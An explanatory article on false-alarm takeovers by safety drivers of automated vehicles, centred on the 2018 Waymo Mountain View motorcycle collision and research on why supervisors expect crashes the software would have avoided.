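# Unnecessary takeovers by safety drivers of automated vehicles, and how vehicle logs reveal them

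## What is a takeover by a safety driver, and when is it a false alarm?

A safety driver is a trained person who sits behind the wheel of an automated vehicle under test, watches how it drives and can take control at any time. Companies also call this person a test driver or a vehicle operator. The automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that steer, brake and accelerate the vehicle while it drives itself. A takeover happens when the safety driver brakes, steers or presses a button to end automated driving.

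Some takeovers prevent a crash. A takeover is a false alarm when the driver mistakenly believes a crash is about to happen, but the vehicle would have slowed down or steered clear on its own. A false alarm may cause only a jolt, but it can also cause a collision. In Mountain View, California, in 2018, a test driver for the self-driving car company Waymo changed lanes to avoid a car and hit a motorcycle.

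People in the vehicle often cannot tell whether a takeover was a false alarm, because it interrupts the system before they can see what it would have done. Engineers work this out afterwards from the vehicle log, a time-stamped record of what the sensors detected, what the software planned and what the driver did. They may also simulate the drive from the moment of the takeover, with the software still in control.

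### The safety driver, the owner and the Level 3 user

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 in its J3016 standard. At Levels 0 and 1, the person does most of the driving. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the person must supervise it constantly. A Level 3 system does all the driving under certain conditions, such as motorway traffic in good weather, but the person must take over when the system signals. A Level 4 system needs no human under its specified conditions because it can bring itself to a safe stop. A Level 5 system would work wherever a person could drive.

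A safety driver may be sitting in a Level 4 vehicle, which is designed to operate without a human driver, but has to watch it as closely as if it were Level 2. *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of testing rules from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), defines the test driver as someone in the driver's seat who monitors the surroundings, supervises the vehicle and its ADS, and can take over immediately. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the rules, lists three things the driver monitors: what is happening around the vehicle, how the steering and brakes are responding, and how the ADS is reacting to the road.

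California also regulates who may be a test driver. The draft requires three years with a licence and a nearly clean record, with no at-fault injury crash in those three years and no drink- or drug-driving conviction in the past ten. The company must teach its drivers, behind the wheel, what its system can and cannot do. It must also train them in defensive driving, including practice at recovering from hazardous situations.

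The owner of a Level 2 consumer car has much the same duty as a safety driver but far less preparation, because no employer has trained them. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes an experiment on Level 2 driving in which participants received the instruction "You need to intervene when it behaves unsafely". An owner on the road has little more guidance than that. Owners are also trying to get somewhere, so comfort and convenience affect their decision to take over.

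A Level 3 user has a different job, in which the duty to act begins when the system asks the driver to take control, a signal called a takeover request. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) calls this person a "fallback ready user". Fallback is what has to happen when the system cannot carry on, which means that either a person drives or the vehicle stops somewhere reasonably safe. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) explains that after the handover the driver is responsible for everything from steering to the choice of route. Someone who has been reading a message has little basis for judging the traffic ahead, and the main worry at Level 3 is a slow or clumsy response to the request. Safety drivers and Level 2 owners watch the road continuously, so they are the ones likely to decide, unprompted, that the car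 is about to fail.

### Where safety drivers still work

In late 2026, testing in California still normally starts with a safety driver. Under the new rules, a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply for commercial deployment, as Mishra (2026) reported for Reuters. Each phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. A company that wants to extend driverless testing to new roads or conditions must first show that it has tested there with a safety driver. The same rules lifted California's ban on automated vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Adopts Sweeping New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, and testing of those trucks will also start with a safety driver.

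Other fleets already run some cars without a safety driver. Nuro, which makes the driving software for a robotaxi it is developing with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, took its safety drivers out of test cars in the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2026. The partners' cars in Houston still had safety operators behind the wheel, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026). A company may therefore have takeovers to study in only some of the cities where it tests.

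### Why drivers take over

Engineers call any switch from automated to manual driving a disengagement. The system starts some of them, for example when a sensor fails or the vehicle reaches the edge of the area it can handle. The driver starts the others, and "takeover" here means only those. Researchers have mostly studied disengagements started by the system, although drivers start more of them on real roads (*An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, 2024). This gap matters because only a takeover that the driver starts can be the driver's false alarm. When a driver responds to a needless takeover request, the fault lies with the system.

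Drivers also take over for reasons unrelated to crashes. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers* describes two attempts to classify takeovers, both using recordings of everyday driving collected by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In one, researchers used a clustering algorithm, which groups similar events, and obtained four types: normal, braking, accelerating and evasive. In the other, researchers manually reviewed 428 disengagements by 14 Cadillac drivers. They classed the drivers' reasons as strategic (to do with the trip, such as taking an exit), manoeuvre (such as overtaking) or control (the moment-to-moment handling of speed and position).

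Neither scheme isolates the takeovers that drivers made to prevent a crash. A braking takeover might be a response to a stopped lorry or to a missed turning, and the recordings do not include the drivers' reasons, which researchers can learn only by asking them. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), a study among Tesla users, drivers described taking over before the car had begun a manoeuvre, because they were uncomfortable, felt unsafe or did not trust it. One said "sometimes I'm just not willing to find out" whether the car would accelerate hard enough when turning left through a gap in oncoming traffic.

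That is a precautionary takeover. The driver has not concluded that the car will crash, but takes over without waiting to find out. Drivers also take over for comfort, because the car follows too closely or brakes too sharply for their taste, or for route-related reasons. In neither case are they predicting a crash. A takeover can be a false alarm only if the driver makes it to prevent a crash, because only then has the driver made a prediction that could be wrong. In practice, these takeovers can be hard to tell apart from precautionary ones. The Tesla study treats some of its precautionary cases as possibly unnecessary, because it was unclear whether the car would have crashed.

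### California's narrower definition

The best-known public counts of disengagements come from California, and they rest on a legal definition much narrower than the everyday one. The version in force until 2026, in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, has two parts for a vehicle with a test driver. A deactivation of the autonomous mode counts

- if it follows a detected fault in the self-driving technology, or
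- if the test driver has to take over at once to keep the vehicle's operation safe.

A test driver who takes the wheel to pull into a petrol station has disengaged the system in the ordinary sense, but the law does not count this as a disengagement. Read literally, the law also excludes many false alarms, because if the car was about to stop by itself, safe operation did not require the driver to act. However, the company can only know that after analysing the log, and the wording does not specify whether it should go by what the driver thought at the time or by what the analysis later found.

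In practice, reporting was even looser than the rule. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) says that different teams reported different things. The DMV has also described disengagements more broadly than the rule did. Its *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), which announced the last full year of figures, describes a disengagement as the safety driver taking control because of a technology failure "or other concern". When the DMV explained why it was abolishing the reports, it went further and wrote that the old rule had covered any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. Readers therefore cannot tell how many false alarms the published totals include.

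The rules that took effect in April 2026 replaced these reports with a count of takeovers made in response to a malfunction or degradation that keeps the ADS from driving reliably. The count excludes takeovers by drivers who wrongly fear a crash when the vehicle is working properly. Monthly reporting began on August 26, 2026.

### What a takeover can lead to

Judging a takeover requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the driver had left the system engaged. Suppose a test car is approaching a queue of stopped traffic. The safety driver sees the brake lights ahead, does not feel the car slowing, and takes over.

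| Outcome | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Averted contact | Without the takeover the vehicle would have touched another road user or object. | The software has not detected the last car in the queue, and the driver stops just short of it. |
| Unsafe driving without contact | The vehicle would have touched nothing, but it would have driven badly. | The car would have stopped, but so late and so hard that the van behind could barely have done the same. |
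| False alarm | The system would have avoided the crash by sound driving. | The car was about to brake smoothly when the driver's foot reached the pedal. |
| Harmful takeover | The result is worse than if the system had stayed engaged. | The car would have stopped in its lane, but the driver swerves and hits a cyclist. |
| Missed intervention | The system was about to crash and the driver did not take over. | The driver trusts the car to brake, and it runs into the queue. |

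A takeover can carry two of these labels. The swerve into the cyclist is both a false alarm and a harmful takeover. A driver who steers into a wall to avoid a gentle bump in the queue has prevented that collision but caused a worse one.

The table includes a row for unsafe driving without contact because avoiding a collision is too low a standard. If the car would have stopped a few inches from the bumper ahead, few people would say the driver was wrong to step in. But someone has to decide how much margin safe driving requires, and requiring more margin reclassifies some false alarms as justified takeovers.

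*InterScenes* (2026), a dataset of encounters between automated vehicles and other road users, includes the shortest time to collision (how soon two vehicles would hit each other if they carried on as they were) and the smallest gap between their outlines. The median smallest gap was 1.366 metres in encounters with a takeover and 2.401 metres in the comparison group, so takeovers tend to happen in tighter situations. But these figures include the effect of the driver's intervention, so they cannot show what the system would have done alone.

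A missed intervention is the opposite error. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception*, the experimenters programmed the car to follow a path towards a side collision with a motorcycle, which it would hit unless the participant acted in time. The system gave no warning. A second motorcycle travelled nearby on a path that never conflicted with the car's. Failing to act for the first motorcycle would have been a missed intervention, and taking over to avoid the second would have been a false alarm. The participant had only the view of the road to tell the two situations apart.

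### False beliefs and unreasonable ones

In every false alarm, the driver expected a crash that was not coming, but the driver did not necessarily judge badly. The driver can usually see what is happening on the road, such as a queue that has stopped and a gap that is closing. Whether the car has detected the danger and will brake in time is something the driver has to infer from how it has behaved so far. If a system brakes a little later than a person would, then for a second or so the driver cannot distinguish it from one that has failed.

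A belief is unreasonable if a competent driver with the same view of the road and the same knowledge of the system would not have formed it. It need not be false. The driver who brakes for the queue because the car shows no sign of slowing may be wrong but still reasonable. A driver who looks up from a phone, panics and grabs the wheel has no good grounds for doing so, even if the car really was about to hit something. In that case, the takeover would count as an averted contact despite the poor supervision.

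Measured distances don't settle whether a takeover was reasonable either. In one *InterScenes* case, the safety driver took over while the gap to the other road user was still fairly large, and said in an interview that they were concerned about how the encounter would develop. The takeover looks unnecessary from the distances alone. A reviewer can weigh the driver's concern against what the driver could see, but the interview doesn't show whether the system would have coped.

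The standard also depends on what the driver knows. California requires test drivers to know the limitations of the technology they supervise. A safety driver who has learned that the system brakes late but reliably for stopped traffic has less reason for alarm than an owner seeing this for the first time, so the same takeover could be reasonable for the owner but a lapse for the safety driver.

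## What happened when a Waymo test driver swerved to avoid a crash in 2018?

On October 19, 2018, a test driver in a Waymo minivan in Mountain View, California, took over from the software because a car was moving into the minivan's lane. The driver steered right and hit a motorcycle. Waymo then simulated the drive without the takeover and concluded that the software would have avoided both vehicles. If that is correct, this was a harmful takeover, because it injured someone without preventing a crash.

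This account comes from Waymo's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle*, which the company had to file with the California DMV. At 7:16 a.m., a Chrysler Pacifica minivan was driving itself west along El Camino Real at about 21 mph, in the middle of three lanes. A box truck was blocking two lanes, and a passenger car on the left began moving into the middle lane to get around it. The test driver took manual control "out of an abundance of caution" and began changing into the right-hand lane. A Honda Rebel motorcycle had been travelling behind the minivan at about 28 mph and had just entered the right-hand lane to overtake. It collided with the minivan's right rear corner.

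The motorcyclist reported injuries and went to hospital. The minivan had minor damage to its rear bumper. The crash happened in daylight and clear weather on a dry road, so the conditions do not help to explain it.

Waymo ticked "Conventional Mode" on the form because a person was driving at the moment of contact. Anyone who sorts California's crash reports by that box alone will count this one as a manual-driving crash, although the software had been driving until moments before.

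### How far the motorcycle moved in two seconds

The motorcycle was going 7 mph (about 3.1 metres per second) faster than the minivan, so in two seconds it gained about 6 metres, a little more than the minivan's length. Since the two met at the minivan's rear corner, the motorcycle must have been about 6 metres behind that corner two seconds earlier. It was probably still in the middle lane then, or just starting to leave it.

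A driver who looked in the right-hand door mirror at that point could have seen an empty lane, but it would no longer have been empty by the time the minivan moved across. The interior mirror might have shown a motorcycle following behind, but its position would not have shown that it was about to pull out. In its accounts, Waymo does not say whether the driver checked any mirror, only that he did not see the motorcyclist change lanes.

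Checking again just before steering would have helped. But if the check took a second, the motorcycle would gain another 3 metres, and the driver would not be watching the car that caused the alarm during that time.

These figures assume steady speeds, and Waymo gave both speeds as approximate. If each is off by up to 1 mph, the closing speed could be from 5 to 9 mph, and the motorcycle would have gained between 4.5 and 8 metres in two seconds. If the minivan braked during the swerve, the motorcycle would have caught up faster. In all of these cases, the motorcycle went from behind the minivan to its rear corner within a few seconds.

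### What the driver watched and what the software tracked

In *The very human challenge of safe driving*, a Waymo blog post from early November 2018, John Krafcik, the chief executive at the time, wrote that the driver was focusing on the car ahead while the system tracked the position, direction and speed of every object around the minivan. He wrote that the system also correctly predicted what the merging car and the motorcyclist would do. In the simulation, it slowed down, shifted slightly within its lane and hit nothing.

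The claim about tracking is easy to believe, because the minivan's sensors cover all directions at once and a person can look in only one. Waymo's *Keeping motorcyclists safe* (2016) described teaching its software to predict how riders weave between lanes, and to move slightly aside to give them room when it was safe, so its cars already made small shifts within the lane. In Mountain View, however, the shift was a response to a car coming from the left, so it was presumably towards the motorcycle's side. Krafcik did not give the direction or the distance. The Pacifica is about two metres wide, which leaves well under a metre on each side in a typical lane.

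The motorcycle was overtaking in the right-hand lane, so the minivan would have missed it by staying in the middle lane, unless the rider moved back. Waymo's claim that the software would also have avoided the passenger car is harder to verify. It depends on how early the software would have braked, how far the car would have come across, and whether the car's driver would have noticed the minivan and held back. The recording cannot show how that driver would have reacted, because the minivan moved out of the way.

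The form also does not identify which two lanes the truck was blocking. If the middle lane was one of them, the minivan would soon have had to stop or change lanes anyway. One reporter, whose article is preserved in cybertechblogger's *Waymo Safety Driver Collides With Motorcyclist* (2018), noted that it was unclear how the system had interpreted the risk from the truck.

### A mistaken belief and a bad manoeuvre

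The driver may have made two separate errors, first in believing that a crash was coming and then in steering into a lane without knowing that it was clear.

Waymo described the driver's belief in two ways. On the DMV form, signed on November 1, it wrote that he acted out of an "abundance of caution". In the blog post, Krafcik wrote that he "reacted quickly to avoid what he thought would be a collision". The difference matters because a precautionary takeover is not a false alarm. Neither document quotes the driver. Krafcik's version fits the events better, since few people change lanes in a hurry just to be careful, and "abundance of caution" may only be a stock phrase. In *Waymo Spins Tragedy Into Triumph for Autonomous Vehicles*, published by The Truth About Cars, Matt Posky found it curious that anyone would take evasive action at such a low speed, unless the other car was merging directly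 into the minivan. Krafcik did write that the other car moved "abruptly".

The takeover was therefore probably a false alarm, but this conclusion depends on both Waymo's simulation and its paraphrase of what the driver thought.

The decision to steer was a mistake even if the driver was right about the other car. If it had been about to touch the minivan, the likely result was a sideswipe, because both vehicles were travelling in the same direction on a city street. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all of it with a safety driver. It reports eight sideswipes, one real and seven simulated, in which another vehicle changed lanes into the space a Waymo car occupied. All eight were in the lowest severity class, in which no injury was expected. Eight mostly simulated events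 are limited evidence, but this is the type of crash the Mountain View driver seems to have feared. By steering right, he accepted an unknown risk to whoever was in the next lane to avoid what would probably have been damaged bodywork.

A driver with a second to act does not make that comparison. Krafcik similarly wrote that people often have to make split-second decisions "with insufficient context".

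### Would braking have done any harm?

If the driver had held the same false belief but had braked and stayed in the lane, the minivan would have done roughly what the software did in the simulation, and the false alarm would probably have gone unnoticed outside the company. Firm, ordinary braking of 3 metres per second squared would have slowed the minivan from 21 mph to about 14 mph in one second and to about 8 mph in two. Waymo did not publish the passenger car's speed, but if it had continued at 21 mph, for illustration, it would have pulled 6 metres further ahead in those two seconds, more than its own length.

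Braking could have caused the motorcycle to hit the minivan from behind. If the motorcycle was already in the right-hand lane, it would have gone past. But if the driver had braked two seconds before the actual collision, the motorcycle might still have been in the middle lane, 6 metres back and closing. At the braking rate above, the rider would have had about one and a quarter seconds to brake or finish pulling out. That is little time, although the rider was watching the minivan and had already decided to pass it. Harder braking by the minivan would have left the rider less time.

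The risk in the Phoenix data also seems to come from vehicles behind the Waymo car. Schwall and colleagues counted sixteen rear-end collisions, real and simulated, and in fifteen of them another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo car. Many were very gentle, but in one simulated case the car braked almost to a stop during a left turn, and a vehicle following too closely hit it at an estimated 16 mph.

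Braking does not always prevent a collision with a motorcycle either. In January 2022, a Waymo car in San Francisco was slowing for a motorcyclist who was signalling a left turn when the test driver took over and kept slowing. The car and motorcycle still collided, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. Waymo listed the car's speed as 2 mph and reported no injuries.

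Braking would probably have been a better response than swerving in Mountain View, provided it was not an emergency stop. The minivan would have stayed in its lane, where other drivers expected it to be, and any collision would probably have been slower. The driver also would not have needed to know what was in the next lane.

### How people reacted

Waymo had a strong interest in the answer, because a crash in which the human had overridden sound software was much easier to explain than one in which the software had failed. On October 30, eleven days after the collision, Waymo won permission to test cars in California without a safety driver, as reported in Pulse Nigeria's *A Waymo self-driving car sent a motorcyclist to the hospital*. It was the first company in the state to do so, according to a San Francisco Chronicle article carried by Government Technology. Public confidence in self-driving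 cars had fallen after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona that March while its safety driver was watching a video.

Trevor Mogg, in Digital Trends' *Safety driver in Waymo autonomous car causes collision with biker*, thought the explanation "certainly seems possible" given the car's all-round sensors, and expected many people to treat the crash as an argument for getting driverless cars on the road sooner. Earlier that year, in June, according to Quartz's *Waymo’s self-driving car crashed because its human driver fell asleep*, a Waymo safety driver appeared to doze off on a Mountain View freeway, switched off the software by touching the accelerator and hit the median.

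Others were sceptical that the software would have avoided the crash. Posky's response was "Of course it would have", though he allowed that the claim might be true. TechHQ's *Human crashes robot-driven car* called "simulation" the key word in Krafcik's statement and noted that Waymo had released no data that would let anyone test it. Motorcyclists argued about the case in the comments on The Vintagent's *Are Waymo Smarts Needed to Protect Motorcyclists* (2018). One reader did not want to be killed by "an underdeveloped computer program", while another replied that the human had made an error the computer would have avoided. A commenter who claimed to develop Waymo's radars also claimed to have access to the real data, but shared none of it.

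A recent collision gave reason to doubt that software handles motorcycles better than people do. In December 2017, a test car from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, began changing lanes to the left in San Francisco, then moved back into the centre lane and collided with a motorcycle passing on the right. The software was driving, and the test driver grabbed the wheel only at the moment of contact, according to Popular Science's *A motorcyclist is suing GM after crashing into its self-driving car*. Cruise and Waymo used different software, and GM cited a police finding that the rider was at fault. Still, the collision was much like the one in Mountain View, except that software was steering instead of a person.

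### What Waymo published

Waymo's public case consisted of the DMV form and the blog post, and the blog post described the simulated alternative in one sentence. Waymo did not release video, sensor data, the simulated path, the smallest distance to either vehicle or the time between takeover and contact. It also did not explain how it had modelled the passenger car's driver. In its report on 2018 California disengagements, Waymo (2019) gave an overall rate of one per 11,017 miles and did not mention the collision.

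There is still some reason to give the company credit. Government Technology reported that Waymo ran such simulations after every disengagement, so it did not invent the exercise to defend itself in this case. Its simulations also sometimes support the driver's decision to take over. Schwall and colleagues found that two of the real collisions in the Phoenix study would have been moderately worse without the takeover. In four other cases, a vehicle tried to pass on the right as the Waymo car prepared to turn right. The safety driver took over each time, and in simulations without the takeover, the car turned and the vehicles collided. Turning across someone's path is harder than staying in a lane, so these cases do not contradict Krafcik's claim, but they show that Waymo's software did not always handle traffic passing on the right.

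The Phoenix study also shows how much more Waymo could have published in 2018. For the more serious simulated collisions, the study gives diagrams, speeds, what the software did and what the researchers assumed about the other driver. The researchers describe such simulations as "informative, but not definitive", whereas Krafcik had written that the company's review "confirmed" that the software would have avoided the collision.

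## Why do drivers expect a crash that the car would have avoided?

Drivers often have to decide whether to take over before they can tell if the car will brake in time. Their expectation depends on how the car has behaved before and on whether they trust the software more than themselves.

The evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others. In simulators, researchers have varied how long drivers have to decide, how accurate drivers are told the system is and how difficult the road is, and measured the effects. The evidence for hidden plans, an unfamiliar driving style, past failures and self-confidence comes mostly from drivers' own accounts. The two main interview studies did not compare those accounts with vehicle logs, so they cannot show which takeovers were unnecessary.

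### A car approaching a stopped queue

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph) towards a queue of stopped traffic. A car braking steadily at a rate *a* from a speed *v* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). The safety driver would normally brake gently, at 2 m/s², and stop in about 56 metres. The software brakes at 3 m/s², which is firmer but still ordinary, and stops in 37.5 metres. In an emergency the driver could brake at 6 m/s² and stop in about 19 metres, but would first need about a second to move a foot to the pedal and press it fully.

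These rates are illustrative. Each distance below is from a car that has not yet slowed down to the point where it should stop, just short of the last vehicle.

| Event | Distance left | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The driver would start braking comfortably | 56.25 m | 0 s |
| The software starts braking | 37.5 m | 1.25 s |
| The driver's last chance to decide on an emergency stop | 33.75 m | 1.5 s |
| Emergency braking has to begin | 18.75 m | 2.5 s |

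For the first 1.25 seconds, a car that is going to brake and a car that has not detected the queue move identically. Once the working car starts to brake, the driver has a quarter of a second to notice. At the end of that time, it has slowed by only 0.75 m/s and is 9 centimetres behind where the other car would be. Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the difference would be even smaller. A driver who wants to be sure of stopping therefore has to decide while the two cases still look alike.

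Small changes to these figures can determine whether a driver can safely wait to see the car brake. A driver whose foot is already over the brake might need only half a second to react, and could then watch the car brake for three quarters of a second before deciding. But if the software braked at 4 m/s², the car would still stop in time, yet it would not start braking until 1.9 seconds, after the slower driver's last safe moment to decide.

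Some Tesla owners describe taking over without knowing whether the car would have corrected itself. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* analysed interviews with 103 users of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, most of whom also used Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, a version for ordinary streets. One recalled having less than half a second to prevent a head-on collision at 40 mph. He thought the car "would have corrected itself", but worried about what would have happened if it hadn't. Another said, "You don't know if it would have turned itself because you intervened".

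The researchers recruited participants through online Tesla communities, and 91% were men. The interviews show which reasons such drivers give, but not how often each reason leads to a takeover.

### Seeing the road but not the plan

Safety drivers would have much less reason to step in if they knew that the software had detected the queue and would start braking at 37.5 metres, but they often lack that information. For *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023), Chu, Zong and colleagues interviewed 26 people in China who had supervised Level 3 or Level 4 cars for eight companies. One said of the car he worked with every day, "I don't know what it's thinking". Most reported that in an emergency they could not find out quickly and accurately what the car had decided, so they preferred their own judgement.

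Most of the drivers said their companies taught them how to operate the car safely but gave no in-depth explanation of how the technology worked. They learned the rest from engineers they rode with, colleagues, and trial and error. One said it had taken him about a year to really get to know the car.

In remote driving, where a person controls the car over a wireless link from a control station, the safety driver does hear the plan. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Learning from Disengagements*, studied 25 trainee remote drivers who covered about 14,000 km in Las Vegas with a safety driver in the car. The remote drivers announced what they were about to do, and the safety driver took over if the remote driver did something else, broke a traffic rule or created a potentially unsafe situation. If a remote driver has announced a stop and the car does not slow down, the safety driver has better grounds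 for alarm than someone who is only guessing that the software has planned a stop.

The study cannot show whether the announcements prevented false alarms, because every remote driver made them. Hans and Adamy also analysed only the 183 takeovers they judged appropriate, which were responses to errors such as braking too late for a sign or drifting out of the lane. Some of these takeovers may not have been needed to prevent a crash, because a remote driver who brakes late may still avoid one.

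Takeovers per 100 km fell steeply over a remote driver's first 400 km, which the researchers attribute to the remote driver's growing skill. Safety drivers may also have become more willing to wait for a remote driver they had seen perform well, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

Drivers also look for the reason when the system issues a takeover request. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues put eight professional driving assessors from the Dutch licensing authority in a car that seemed to drive itself through traffic jams but had a hidden professional driver (a "Wizard of Oz" study). The assessors sat in the back with a dummy steering wheel and a live view of the road, and said what they were thinking.

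When a takeover request appeared, the expert drivers usually pressed the buttons to take control at once and looked for the cause as they did so or afterwards. One agreed that his takeover had been "just a startle reaction". Another looked for a reason and found none. These takeovers were not false alarms by the drivers, who were responding to a request, but they show that even experts may act before they understand the situation.

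### When the car drives differently from the driver

In the queue example, the driver worries because the software brakes later than they would. Several Tesla owners described this kind of mismatch. One said the car usually did the right thing, but not always "as early as I would do it myself", and that he "pretty much always" took over at that point. Another thought the car would probably get through corners safely but took over when he felt uncomfortable, because "it doesn't drive like me".

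The first driver's takeovers may have been false alarms, if he thought the car's lateness meant it was about to fail. The second driver seems to have taken over for comfort.

Recording drivers' reasons immediately avoids some problems with memory. For *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, 17 Porsche employees commuted for a week in cars with a function that controlled speed but not steering. After each intervention, whether pressing a pedal or only changing the set speed, they recorded a spoken explanation. They intervened 3,335 times in 4,334 km, about once every 1.3 km. Their most common aim was to match the car's behaviour to their own preferences. One driver, for example, accelerated because the car was taking a bend too slowly.

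A difference in driving style is therefore enough to make people intervene very often, but many of these interventions have nothing to do with fear. All the drivers knew the system and the route well, because earlier trials had shown that people were more cautious when either was unfamiliar. A safety driver in a new city may know neither well. Some Tesla owners likewise said they switched the system off in places where they had not seen it drive.

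The Dutch assessors took over 43 times without a request, and their comments suggest they too were often correcting the car's driving style. They objected when it drove too slowly or left a gap large enough for other cars to cut into. One called such a gap "a potentially dangerous situation", so he was partly concerned about safety, but he was not predicting that the car would drive into something.

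The count of 43 is also partly a result of how the researchers ran the study. Three of the four experimenters more often let a situation such as a large gap develop, which led to many of the unprompted takeovers. A professional was actually driving and had been told to put safety first, so any assessor who took over for fear of a crash was very probably mistaken.

### Attention to a single threat

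A driver who stares at one hazard may miss evidence that the car can deal with it, such as an empty adjacent lane or a vehicle ahead that has started moving. Waymo explained the Mountain View collision in a similar way, although in that case narrow attention explains the swerve better than the expectation of a crash.

This cause has the weakest support. In the study by Chu and colleagues, 24 of the 26 safety drivers said that supervising the car required much more attention than driving it themselves. One said that novices sometimes fail to take in the surroundings, including the traffic behind. But people cannot reliably report what they did not notice, and the researchers acknowledge that some may have been unwilling to admit lapses. The assessors in the Dutch study kept checking their mirrors and the neighbouring lanes, which suggests that training can broaden attention, at least in slow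 traffic and when no crash seems imminent.

Testing whether drivers' attention narrows would require eye-tracking during takeovers that later turned out to be needless. If it does, drivers should look longer at the feared hazard and less at mirrors and other traffic than they do before takeovers for other reasons.

### Past failures, new software and injuries

Drivers judge what the car will do partly from what it has done before. One Tesla owner stopped using the system for about a month after his car braked from 80 mph to about 40 on a clear motorway for no visible reason, a fault known as phantom braking. A safety driver in China said his company had told him that the radar often missed low objects, but he found this hard to act on when one suddenly appeared, and being startled made him remember the limitation.

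A lesson of this kind can lead to false alarms if the driver applies it too widely or if engineers have since fixed the fault. But engineers can also be wrong that a fault is fixed. One safety driver almost hit an obstacle while testing a car that an engineer had declared fixed.

New software makes past experience less useful. Safety drivers told Chu and colleagues that engineers usually gave them only a rough idea of what had changed in an update, so they had to learn on the road what the new version could do. Some Tesla owners dealt with updates more systematically. One tried each new version on the same stretches of road. If the car did something really bad on a stretch a few times, the owner stopped using the system there until the next update. Safety drivers can't do this because they have to keep testing the system.

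Injuries to test drivers, reported in 2026, are another possible reason for distrust. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, summarises a TechCrunch investigation of US workplace-safety records. The investigation found at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025 at Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Zoox test drivers said that, as of July 2026, their modified Toyota Highlanders still braked too hard when the system wrongly detected something on the road. One Waymo driver took 175 days off work after the car braked hard for children in its path.

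Estrada (2026) reports in *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* that test drivers' injuries included sprains, back pain and whiplash. The number of injuries rose as the companies drove more test miles, so the rise alone does not show that the cars became more dangerous per mile.

It is plausible that a driver with whiplash will take over sooner next time, but the records cover injuries, not takeovers. A driver who has felt the car brake hard for nothing may also learn to press the accelerator when it brakes on an empty road, but has no special reason to expect it to fail to brake for a stopped queue. In the case of the children, the car may even have been right to brake hard.

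### Trusting oneself more than the car

*Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* reviews earlier research suggesting that people tend to use automation when they think it more reliable than themselves, and to switch it off when they trust their own ability more than the system. Companies choose safety drivers for their driving skill, and the 26 in China had an average of 6.8 years' professional driving experience, so one would expect them to favour their own judgement.

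In the interviews, 21 of the 26 participants said that in a risky situation they would rather take control themselves, even if the car's decision might be right. One said he would keep overruling the car even if it had been right many times and he had been wrong. Another felt "relieved and safer" with the wheel in his hands.

This is strong evidence that these drivers prefer to be in control, but weaker evidence that they wrongly expect crashes. A driver who takes over while accepting that the car may be handling the situation correctly has made a precautionary takeover.

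Fear of blame adds to the pressure to take over. In China at the time, safety drivers were legally responsible even while the software was driving, and eight of the 26 said their companies would punish or dismiss them for accidents. One pointed out that a driver who takes over just before a crash may be blamed for helping to cause it, while a driver who does nothing has failed at the job. Most still said they would take over, including one who described a takeover as "better than an accident".

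Companies can make drivers quicker or slower to take over. One driver's employer wanted drivers to wait longer before taking over, so that engineers could see how the car reacted. Another driver's manager told staff to take over promptly whenever something felt wrong. The drivers said they followed such guidance in ordinary situations but forgot it when they sensed danger.

### What happens when drivers have less time

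Interviews cannot show how much time pressure itself changes decisions. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, with experiments in which the system gave the driver spoken advice. They first asked 315 people to assume the advice was correct and rate the outcomes of different choices from −10 to 10. In one task, a car might be coming from the side at a junction, and the driver could either avoid it or carry on.

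| Driver's choice | System advises avoiding | System advises carrying on |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 5.57 | 0.25 |
| Carry on | −3.96 | 2.77 |

On average, people rated avoiding a car that was not there at almost zero, so they saw little loss in an unnecessary precaution.

The researchers' model combines these ratings with the accuracy of the system. Suppose the system advises carrying on and is right 90% of the time. Carrying on is then worth 0.9 × 2.77 + 0.1 × (−3.96), or about 2.1, and avoiding is worth about 0.8. If it is right only 60% of the time, carrying on is worth about 0.1 and avoiding about 2.4. The model therefore predicts that a driver who thinks the system is unreliable will avoid cars that are not there, even with plenty of time to think.

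In a simulator, 54 people had enough time to make such choices and were told the system's accuracy. They followed the advice more often when the accuracy was higher, as the model predicts. In the junction task, they also chose to avoid less often overall at higher accuracy, although no two accuracy levels differed significantly on that measure.

Another 54 people had 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 seconds to decide, with a system that was right 90% of the time. By the model's measure, the value of their choices was on average 24% below the best possible with 2.5 seconds and 49% below it with half a second. In an overtaking task, people with less time more often chose the cautious option of staying behind, but in the junction task they more often followed the system's advice.

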